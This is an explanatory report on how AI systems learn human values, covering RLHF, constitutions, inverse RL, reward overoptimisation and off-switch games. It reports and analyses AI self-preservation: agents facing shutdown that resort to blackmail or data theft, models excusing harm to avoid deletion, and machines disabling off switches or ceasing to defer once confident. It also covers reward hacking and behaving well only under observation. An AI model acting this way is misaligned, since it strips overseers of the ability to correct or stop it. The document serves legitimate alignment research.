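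Knoks and Slavkovik raise another problem, which is that moral reasons differ in kind. In their example, someone has to break a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The child's life clearly outweighs the promise, but the promise still matters, so the person owes the friend an apology. A single reward records only the result of this weighing, so it can't explain why an apology is owed. A machine asked to justify its choice could answer only that the choice had the highest total.

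Some values may also be impossible to weigh against each other. Abel and colleagues give the example of a walk on the beach and breakfast, which seem to have no common unit. Suppose someone can't choose between two careers. If they were exactly equal in value to her, a pay rise of one pound in either job would settle the choice. Usually it wouldn't, and giving each career a single number can't represent her preferences. The noisy choice models used in IRL would treat her indecision as a near-tie. That does little harm in everyday decisions, but a machine that looked for the highest total would act on a difference that she doesn't recognise.

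In principle, a reward function can handle most of these problems. It can depend on whether someone made a promise or gave permission, and in a fixed environment a designer can always make a chosen policy optimal by rewarding exactly what it does. But to write such a reward function, the designer must already know what is right in every situation. It would be more useful to have the machine maximise its return only among policies that never break certain rules, or keep a separate reward function for each value, instead of relying on a single sum of rewards.

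Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose work Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, rank several reward functions in order of importance. The agent maximises the most important one first and uses the next only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. If a right is ranked above other benefits, no amount of those benefits can override it. But the ranking is the same in every situation, and the correct ranking may depend on what is at stake. A promise should give way to saving a drowning child, but it might outweigh someone's welfare when much less is at stake.

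*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a formal logic of obligations to define a duty of "benevolence" for Pac-Man and trains an agent to comply with it. The agent behaved just like one that was simply forbidden to eat ghosts. The experiment shows that RL can work with explicit duties, but people wrote this duty rather than having the agent learn it from anyone's conduct.

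Learning a duty from conduct alone is harder, because a duty and a strong preference usually lead to the same behaviour. An official who has turned down every bribe may be incorruptible, or may never have been offered enough. The difference appears only when the stakes are extreme, and records of ordinary life contain few such cases. The observer could ask the official, but he may not know whether he would refuse a much larger bribe until someone offers him one.

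## How are values put into language models today?

Developers of language models ask people which of two answers is better, or they write down how a model should behave and train it to comply. They rarely infer values from what people do. Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models, but mostly on a small scale.

### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices and then use RL to train the language model to write answers that score highly.

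Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argued for learning a reward from people's feedback. Demonstrating a task requires knowing how to do it well, while giving feedback only requires recognising a good result. If judging is easier than doing, as they assume for many tasks, a system can learn to outperform the people who train it. They note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as giving one, though asking for an explanation usually makes judging easier again.

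The reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which T-REX applies to ranked demonstrations, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a user asks whether a mole on her arm is dangerous. Answer A lists the warning signs and suggests seeing a doctor, and answer B tells her not to worry. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. If the person picks A, training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the person picks B, training pushes the scores the other way about 2.7 times as hard, because the reward model gave that choice only a 27% chance. If 90 out of 100 people preferred A, the best-fitting gap would be ln(90/10), or about 2.2.

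Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The comparisons therefore show which answer people prefer, but not whether either is acceptable, because a person shown two harmful answers still has to pick one.

For the RL stage, developers have mostly used PPO, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The changes in the model's probabilities act as an implicit reward. Sun and van der Schaar report that PPO can outperform DPO when carefully tuned, but DPO is easier to train reliably.

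Human judgements are also biased. People tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference along with the ones developers want. A single reward model also blends the preferences of people who disagree. Sun and van der Schaar describe work by Luo and colleagues in which a reward split into several components better separated these preferences. The first component matched the majority's choices, and others captured different attributes of an answer.

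### How preference training relates to IRL

Sun and van der Schaar classify RLHF and DPO as forms of IRL because both work backwards from human choices to the aims behind them. The Bradley–Terry formula is also a model of rationality, in which people usually choose the better answer but make more mistakes when the two answers are close in quality.

RLHF uses different evidence, though. The neighbour in the garden watches what the walker does in pursuit of her own aims, while in RLHF a person judges text that a machine wrote, often about someone else's problem. This can be an advantage because, if the walker often gives in to temptation, her judgements may leave out the lapses that would mislead someone watching her.

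But people can judge an answer with little effort or sacrifice. Someone can approve of an answer that recommends generosity without giving anything away, or prefer an answer because it sounds confident. People's conduct shows what they will give up for their aims, but RLHF doesn't collect evidence of conduct. It is best seen as a relative of IRL that learns what people approve of in a model's output.

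### Written specifications and constitutions

Pachocki distinguishes between goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means that an AI system tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, which includes knowing whose instructions take priority. Value alignment means that it holds high-level principles and applies them sensibly when goals conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. For example, if a company asks an agent to reduce its storage costs, an agent with good goal alignment will try to do so, and one that also has good value alignment will leave another team's only backups alone, even if nobody mentioned them.

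Pachocki acknowledges that the boundary is blurry, because pursuing someone's goal properly requires working out the intentions and values behind it. He considers value alignment the more important problem in the long term. In September 2026 he described two broad kinds of alignment training that developers currently use.

The first method is to reward good behaviour during RL. A grader, usually another AI model, checks whether the model's actions are consistent with a preference model, a written specification or a "constitution", and the reward depends on the result. With a written document, developers can state a principle once instead of collecting human comparisons for every case it covers.

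Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is about 30,000 words long. Its primary author, Amanda Askell, describes it in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* as an attempt to tell Claude where it stands in the world and what is important, so that it can judge hard cases well. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports on a study that divided the document into 205 rules. Newer models trained on the constitution were much less likely to break these rules than older models, although Claude still occasionally used fabricated data. This is encouraging, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so the constitution may not account for all of the improvement.

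According to Pachocki, this first method can be brittle in situations that the training did not cover, and he thinks this weakness was behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Drawing on human text

The second method uses what a model has already learned from pre-training. Developers can write documents that encourage aligned behaviour and add them to the training data. They can also steer the model towards the well-behaved characters among the many it can imitate.

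This method became practical because language models learn a lot about people from text. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. A system such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, gave little reason to think it could. But a language model has some grasp of what "harmful" means before anyone gives it a rule about harm. Constitutions also depend on this understanding, because a model can't follow a written principle if it doesn't understand the words.

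The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme. After pre-training, but before training on examples of good behaviour, they trained models on synthetic memos, reports and case studies that discussed a written specification and the reasons for it. They then tested the models as agents that discover they are about to be shut down and could respond with blackmail, espionage or theft of data. These are the average rates of misaligned behaviour:

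| Model | Without the extra documents | With the extra documents | OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 5% | 48% |

The new method also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data (examples for further training) for comparable results. But the team studied only one form of misalignment and did not test whether the improvement persists under strong RL.

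That test matters because Pachocki is concerned that this second method may not withstand further optimisation. His warning that well-meaning reasoning can bend to fit hard objectives applies here, and developers of reasoning models apply this kind of optimisation pressure.

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that models are easily misaligned because developers add values only after the main capabilities are in place. They propose building values in from the start. This might make the values more deeply rooted, but long RL afterwards could still weaken them.

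Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though he gives no figures. He warns that progress on alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in intelligence.

### Rewards learned from expert answers

Language models are in one way an easy setting for IRL. Each action adds a token to the text, so its effect is always known, whereas an observer of a robot may not know what each movement will do. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe text generation as a decision problem in which only the reward function is missing.

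The simplest way to learn from expert answers is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to make those answers more probable. This is behaviour cloning. An alternative closer to IRL trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell expert answers from the model's own. If it gives an answer a probability D of having come from an expert, the answer's reward is

r = log D − log(1 − D)

If the discriminator assigns an answer an 80% probability of being an expert's, the answer gets a reward of +1.39. A probability of 50% gives a reward of 0, and 20% gives −1.39. RL makes high-scoring answers more likely, the discriminator then trains on the model's new attempts, and the process repeats.

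Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything an expert wrote, so the model learns to cover every kind of expert answer. Training with a discriminator penalises the model for writing things that experts wouldn't write, so it tends to concentrate on fewer kinds of answer. If the model ever matched the experts perfectly, the best possible discriminator would give every answer a 50% probability of having been written by an expert, and every reward would be zero. The reward is therefore useful for training, but it is not a lasting description of what experts value.

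Markus Wulfmeier of Google DeepMind and his colleagues explored IRL as a way to train language models in 2024. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tried to learn a reward that people can also read. Their method, PARED, uses a discriminator whose only input is a small set of features describing each whole answer. The learned reward improved results for both a base model and a model already fine-tuned with supervision. It worked as a training signal for RL and for choosing the best of several finished answers. They also used it to train a single model to adapt its answers to different audiences.

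The same idea could extend RL for reasoning to subjects where experts have written good answers but no program can check a new one, such as legal advice. The model would write a chain of thought and an answer, and the discriminator would compare only the answer with the expert's. The danger is that the discriminator would learn surface features of expert writing, such as length or vocabulary. This method also trains the model to match expert answers, and a superintelligent system would have to produce much better ones.

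### Working out what a model learned to pursue

Researchers can also use IRL to infer a language model's aims. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on models whose reward they already knew. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then compared the models' outputs from before and after training and searched for a reward function that would explain the difference.

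For each prompt, they took a non-toxic output from the trained model and a toxic one from the original. If x is the inferred reward of the first minus that of the second, the algorithm minimises

−x if x is positive, and −2x if x is negative

A gap of 0.5 in the right direction subtracts 0.5 from the total, while the same gap in the wrong direction adds 1. Ranking a toxic output above a non-toxic one therefore changes the total twice as much as ranking the pair correctly by the same gap.

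The reward inferred from the smaller model correctly classified 84.2% of texts as toxic or not, and the one inferred from the larger model 88.5%, although the paper's abstract says "up to 85%". Both were slightly more accurate than the reward used to train the models. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models with the inferred rewards, and these did as well or better on toxicity tests.

In a simpler test with sentences such as "The cake is horrible", adding toxic examples made the inferred reward more accurate, while adding more non-toxic ones made it less accurate. Similarly, the walker's lapses revealed more about her penalty for trampling flowers than another faultless detour would have.

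However, the researchers chose pairs of outputs that differed in toxicity, which made it much easier for the algorithm to find a reward that depended on toxicity. An auditor looking for an unknown aim wouldn't know which outputs to compare. The models were also tiny by current standards.

Later work tries to make the method more useful for audits:

- Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report better results than earlier IRL methods on models trained to avoid toxic language.
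- *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over possible rewards, as Bayesian IRL does, so that an auditor can see how much the evidence leaves open.
- *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward as a separate network, then looks inside it for features associated with reward hacking, so that developers can try to repair them.

These methods have the same ambiguity as IRL. If a model behaves well because it expects someone to be watching, its observed outputs will still fit a reward for good behaviour. But unlike the neighbour in the garden, auditors can run a model in thousands of invented situations and inspect its network.

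### How models weigh honesty against kindness

A model trained to be honest and kind sometimes has to choose between the two. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how models make this choice, using a method from the psychology of polite speech. In one scenario, someone asks a speaker's opinion of a cake that the speaker privately rates between one and five stars. The model chooses the speaker's reply from eight options, such as "terrible" or "not amazing".

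The psychological model, which Yoon and colleagues fitted to human choices in 2020, assumes that the speaker maximises

U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation

Information is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating. Kindness is the rating the reply leads the listener to expect. Presentation measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The speaker is more likely to choose better replies, but doesn't always choose the best one.

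A simplified example with invented numbers leaves out presentation. The cake deserves one star. The listener infers this with a probability of 80% from "terrible", 30% from "not amazing" and 1% from "good", and expects average ratings of 1.2, 2.3 and 4 stars respectively. The total value of each reply depends on the weights:

| Weight on information / kindness | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Good" |
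|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −2.02 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.60 | 2.28 |

The speaker's preferred reply changes from the blunt truth to a tactful hint and then to a lie. An observer who sees enough replies can infer the weights behind them. This is inverse reinforcement learning with a rationality model taken from psychology.

Murthy and colleagues applied this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The balance a speaker projects runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. A small amount of reasoning before answering moved the models' balance towards information by 0.23 on average, and a medium amount by 0.21. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models in the expected direction, but much more strongly than they shifted people. When told to make someone feel good, the models put a high weight on presentation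 and low weights on both information and actual kindness. The researchers suggest this combination is a sign of sycophancy, though they haven't checked it on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

They also followed two open models through preference training, using two sets of preferences and both PPO and DPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The preferences that emphasised harmlessness generally led the models to put more weight on kindness, while those that emphasised following instructions and truthfulness led them to put more weight on information. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the preferences or the algorithm, and the differences between the two models persisted. Preference training therefore adjusted values the models already had, which fits the importance Pachocki gives to pre-training.

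The method depends on researchers choosing the right values in advance. A language model might pick "not amazing" because the phrase is common in online reviews, but the method would still fit weights that make the choice look like a compromise between honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the values in a model of human speech may not be the best ones for describing a machine.

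### Why infer values that people can write down?

The best argument for writing values down comes from another experiment by Li's team. The Decoder reports that the team started with two identical models. It trained one on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux, to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. It then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first model favoured pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products in unrelated areas such as art and fashion.

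The examples of behaviour were the same, so the written reasons caused the difference. A machine using IRL on those cheese preferences could not have inferred which reason was right. The walker's detour round a muddy flower bed was ambiguous in the same way, and she could have explained it in a sentence.

People can also read a written document and object to it. Askell told W Magazine that someone had pointed out Claude's tendency to avoid religion when discussing grief, even though many religious people would find a reminder of their tradition helpful. Nobody could have found that omission by reading the weights of a reward model. Philosophers, legal scholars, AI researchers and two Catholic priests gave feedback on the constitution. Askell hopes to consult a much wider range of groups, but for now Anthropic decides whom to ask and what to change.

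The main reason for learning values instead, given by Leike and colleagues, is that some intentions may have no short, exact statement, and people can often recognise what they want without being able to define it. This argument was stronger in 2018, when a written aim usually had to be a formula or a program. A language model can now work with a word like "considerate" without a definition, although it still has to apply the word to cases that the people who wrote the aim never thought of.

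Written rules can also conflict. In Semafor's example, a model that an operator tells to lie must break either a rule about honesty or a rule about following instructions. Models can also reinterpret rules. In Li's experiments, models given only rules sometimes justified harmful behaviour by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. Specifications that explained the values behind the rules generalised better, so reinterpretation is a stronger objection to a bare list of rules than to a constitution that gives reasons. Human judgements about difficult cases could help settle the remaining conflicts, and RLHF is one way to collect them.

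People's behavior can also reveal preferences that nobody thinks to write down, such as how blunt people in a particular office like their colleagues to be. But behavior is a worse guide than text to broad ethical principles. For example, in a town where most people take bribes, people may still write laws and newspaper articles that condemn bribery.

Inferring values from behaviour has a clearer role after training. A constitution describes the values its authors wanted a model to have, but the model may have learned something else, so developers still need evidence of what the model does when its principles and its task conflict.

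## What happens when a superhuman optimiser pursues an inferred goal?

Suppose the neighbour has correctly inferred the walker's rewards, +10 for getting home and −3 for treading on flowers, and gives them to a machine that can do anything a gardener can. The machine digs up the flower bed. The walker can now go straight home without treading on any flowers, for a return of 10 instead of 8.1. The inferred rewards had predicted every walk she took, but she never had the option of removing the bed, so her walks gave no evidence of whether she wanted the flowers to exist.

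An inferred reward is most reliable for behaviour similar to the behaviour it was inferred from. A stronger optimiser considers more options, and the ones with the highest inferred reward may be unlike anything people have done. Greater capability can therefore make the same error in the goal more harmful. Researchers have measured this effect with learned reward models, which are much simpler than human values but can be tested.

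### A proxy and a gold reward

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results against the gold reward.

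They optimised in two ways. One was RL, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point by the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities, and defined d as its square root. The gold reward, counted from 0 at the start, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

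RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α mainly reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors offset that gain. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With RL, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

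| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who sees only that score gets no warning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

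One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, though. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes with a slightly higher gold reward than the sponge.

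The fall requires an error in the proxy that grows as the model leaves the training data. For instance, a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so when answers have become far too long. The machine that dug up the flower bed made this kind of error. Random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward keeps rising at half the speed of the proxy.

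The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods such as DPO.

These experiments probably understate the danger from a superhuman system. Gao and colleagues note that their language models were too weak to deliberately manipulate the proxy, and that their curves may not hold for models that can. The gold reward was also exact by definition, whereas human labels can differ from what people want.

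### Better reward models and more data

Larger proxies had a lower β, which makes the peak later and higher. In the invented example, halving β doubles the best gold reward from 1 to 2. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger did not make the peak come earlier. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

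In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models as judges. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories and used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter model's five best gold ratings averaged 1,467 Elo points when it was trained with a judge of the same size, and 1,630 when it was trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge. On the usual Elo scale, the model trained with the larger judge would win about 72% of comparisons with the other. Using a judge larger than the system it trains can therefore still be worthwhile.

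More accurate judges did not always train better writers. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons, writers trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak. One judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the earlier version trained a better writer.

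The gold judge also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did well. A different judge chose the stories from those judges' writers in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. In one run, 94% of the stories from the writer's best stage had the same opening line. The gold judge rated that writer highly, but human readers would presumably have got tired of the repetition.

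More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true reward, Δ:

Δ ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The symbols have these meanings:

- σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers.
- K is the KL divergence the developer allows.
- M is the number of comparisons in the training data.
- p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

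If σ and p are both 1 and K is unlimited, the gain is at most 3.9 with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times more data raises the limit by only 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold reward grew about as slowly as the theory predicts.

The theory assumes that each answer's reward is independent of every other's, so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. Human values have more structure, so someone who learns that people dislike pain in one situation can apply this in many others. But the proxies in the experiments could also generalise, and they improved just as slowly. The experiments only selected among sampled answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judgements and full RL training to later work.

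*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a more pessimistic result, in which an agent that optimises such an objective over a very large set of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. In that model, reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it, so the result doesn't cover a system that also follows rules about its actions.

A developer can also collect fresh judgements and retrain the proxy as the system changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty, so each further round adds less. This remedy depends on whether people can judge the new behaviour and whether the system lets them correct it.

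### A machine that is unsure of the goal

Russell's proposal is that the machine should never treat an inferred reward as final. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the idea a formal version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), now usually called an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the machine, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and learns from what the human does. Both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of R. The machine would gain nothing by fooling the human into approving of a bad result, because its return depends on θ, not on her approval.

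In ordinary IRL, people act as if nobody were learning from them. In an assistance game, a person can sometimes do better by teaching the machine. Suppose the walker's c is 1.8, and a machine that will soon run errands for her considers 0, 1.8 and 3 equally likely. If the machine weren't learning from her, she should cross the bed, for a return of 8.2 instead of 8.1. But if she crosses, the machine will conclude that c is 0 or 1.8, with an average of 0.9. In a garden where the path takes two steps, it would then cross for an expected 9.1 instead of going round for 9, although that crossing is worth only 8.2 to her. If she goes round the first time, the machine infers a c of 3 and goes round too. She loses 0.1 once and gains 0.8 on every later errand.

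Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern when they solved larger games by computer. The simulated human acted to teach the machine, which got more reward when it interpreted her actions as teaching.

Inverse reward design applies this uncertainty to a written reward function. The machine assumes that the designer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) tests this in a small world called Lavaland. A designer writes rewards for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass, and the robot then meets lava for the first time. Her rewards worked equally well in training whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it, so the robot can't infer her view of lava from them. If the robot also plans cautiously, this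 uncertainty leads it to avoid lava, even when nobody has given it a feature for lava. Similarly, a machine in the garden could recognise that it can't infer from a penalty for trampling, written for gardens with flower beds, whether digging one up is acceptable.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether an uncertain machine would let people switch it off. The machine is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

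Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and the human always knows which:

| Machine's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The machine's incentive to leave the switch alone is

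Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. In the example, Δ is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the human's choice carrying information. If she pressed the switch at random half of the time, waiting would be worth −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. A machine that is certain of its goal can learn nothing from her choice, so it gains nothing by waiting and does worse if she might make a mistake.

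### When the machine stops deferring

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. The machine's best choice then depends on how sure it is that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Propose and wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.89 |

At 95%, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45, slightly less than acting, so the machine stops deferring. The threshold is 94.7%, and it rises to 99.5% if the human makes mistakes only 1% of the time. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned all it can from people, their instructions give it no new evidence, and it has no other reason to obey them.

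Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with a source of information besides the human may disable the switch first, then learn what it needs and decide. With the original 60% probability that the action is good, waiting for the fallible human is worth 4.6, while disabling the switch and finding out for certain whether the action is good would be worth 6.

One reply is that a machine in this position is right to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. If the machine's 95% estimate is accurate, ignoring the human produces slightly better results by her own values.

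But one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. If the machine's 95% estimate is right, deferring unnecessarily loses 0.05. If the true probability is only 60%, acting has an expected value of −2 and deferring 4.6, so overconfidence loses 6.6. Designers should prefer deference if they see more than about a 0.75% chance that the machine is overconfident in this way. If the machine included the same doubt in its own calculation, its estimate would fall below 94.7% and it would defer. The disagreement is about whether designers can make a machine doubt its own model enough.

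Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that designers can't rely on this. Suppose a programming error reverses one sign, so the machine counts the harmful case as +20 instead of −20. It then calculates the expected value of acting as 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, when the true value is −2. Because the action scores as good in both cases, the machine treats any attempt to switch it off as a mistake. It is still uncertain which case it is in, but that uncertainty doesn't cover the programming error.

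In Carey's game, the machine has a reversed sign 10% of the time, and in half of those cases it causes a loss of 50. The expected loss is therefore 2.5, while the best possible outcome is 2, so no advice from the human makes the game worth playing. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9, but the loss returns if the machine can take a route on which nobody can press the switch. Compensating the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably help, since it may still avoid the switch for a trivial gain.

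Testing might catch a crude bug like the one in Carey's example, but an error in the machine's model of people would be harder to find. Suppose the human makes mistakes 1% of the time, but the machine believes it is 10%. At 97% confidence the machine acts, which is worth 9.1, when waiting would have been worth 9.6. The loss is small because the 97% is still correct. In practice, the machine also uses its model of how people make mistakes to infer what they want. A machine that takes a tempted walker's lapses for her real wishes will treat her objection to crossing as the mistake.

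Designers could make the machine less certain about its goal than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which would be very large for a superhuman system. Such a system would also know things that people don't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that this can lead even a machine with the right goal to resist being switched off.

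The same source describes an alternative by Nayebi, who ranks several aims in strict order instead of relying on uncertainty about preferences. Nayebi proves that this design meets formal criteria for accepting correction. The design avoids the problem of fully updated deference, because what the machine learns about people's wishes can't outweigh a higher-ranked aim. But the proof applies to a specified set of aims, and developers would still have to train a system that has them.

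### An assistance game in Minecraft

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It is a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Both players receive +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

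The assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the person's plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place at first and so learns to stop building. AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero by also training the network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search for helpful moves.

Training also required a simulated person. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people, trained a model to imitate them, and combined it with planning because the model alone built too slowly. With this simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and saved around 65 of the 245 actions needed without help. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%.

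Real people rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The assistant learned from corrections. When a person broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with full RLHF, which they considered difficult to apply to this game.

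This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure which of an enormous number of goals it should pursue, but much weaker evidence about ethical goals. The training program could compare each block with an exact plan of the house, and nobody has such a plan for human values. A misplaced block lowered the score by one point and was easy to remove, and the person always knew what she wanted. The assistant also had no reason to resist correction, since the game had no off switch for it to disable.

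Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. One model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. This would encourage the assistant to ask questions. The assistant would also gain less from deceiving the simulated user because the judge would know the task, although the judge would itself be another proxy.

### Limiting the optimisation

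If nobody can make the inferred goal accurate enough, developers could optimise it less. The simplest way is to keep the trained system close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that penalising KL divergence from that starting point worked much like stopping training early, and gave no higher gold reward at the same divergence.

A strong penalty can also waste most of the possible gain. Over the range that Raychev and colleagues tested, the weakest penalty allowed a peak gold rating of about 1,120, while the strongest kept it below 400. They could measure these peaks because they had a gold judge, whereas a developer working with human values would have to guess where the peak is.

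Jessica Taylor proposed another approach, the quantiliser, in 2016. Instead of taking the plan with the highest score, it starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people might choose, and picks at random from the best-scoring share. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans and the one with the highest score is secretly catastrophic. If the scores follow a bell curve, the results are roughly these:

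| Method | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of the catastrophic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000 plans | 0 | 0.1% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1.8 | 1% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 2.7 | 10% |
| Highest score | 3.2 | 100% |

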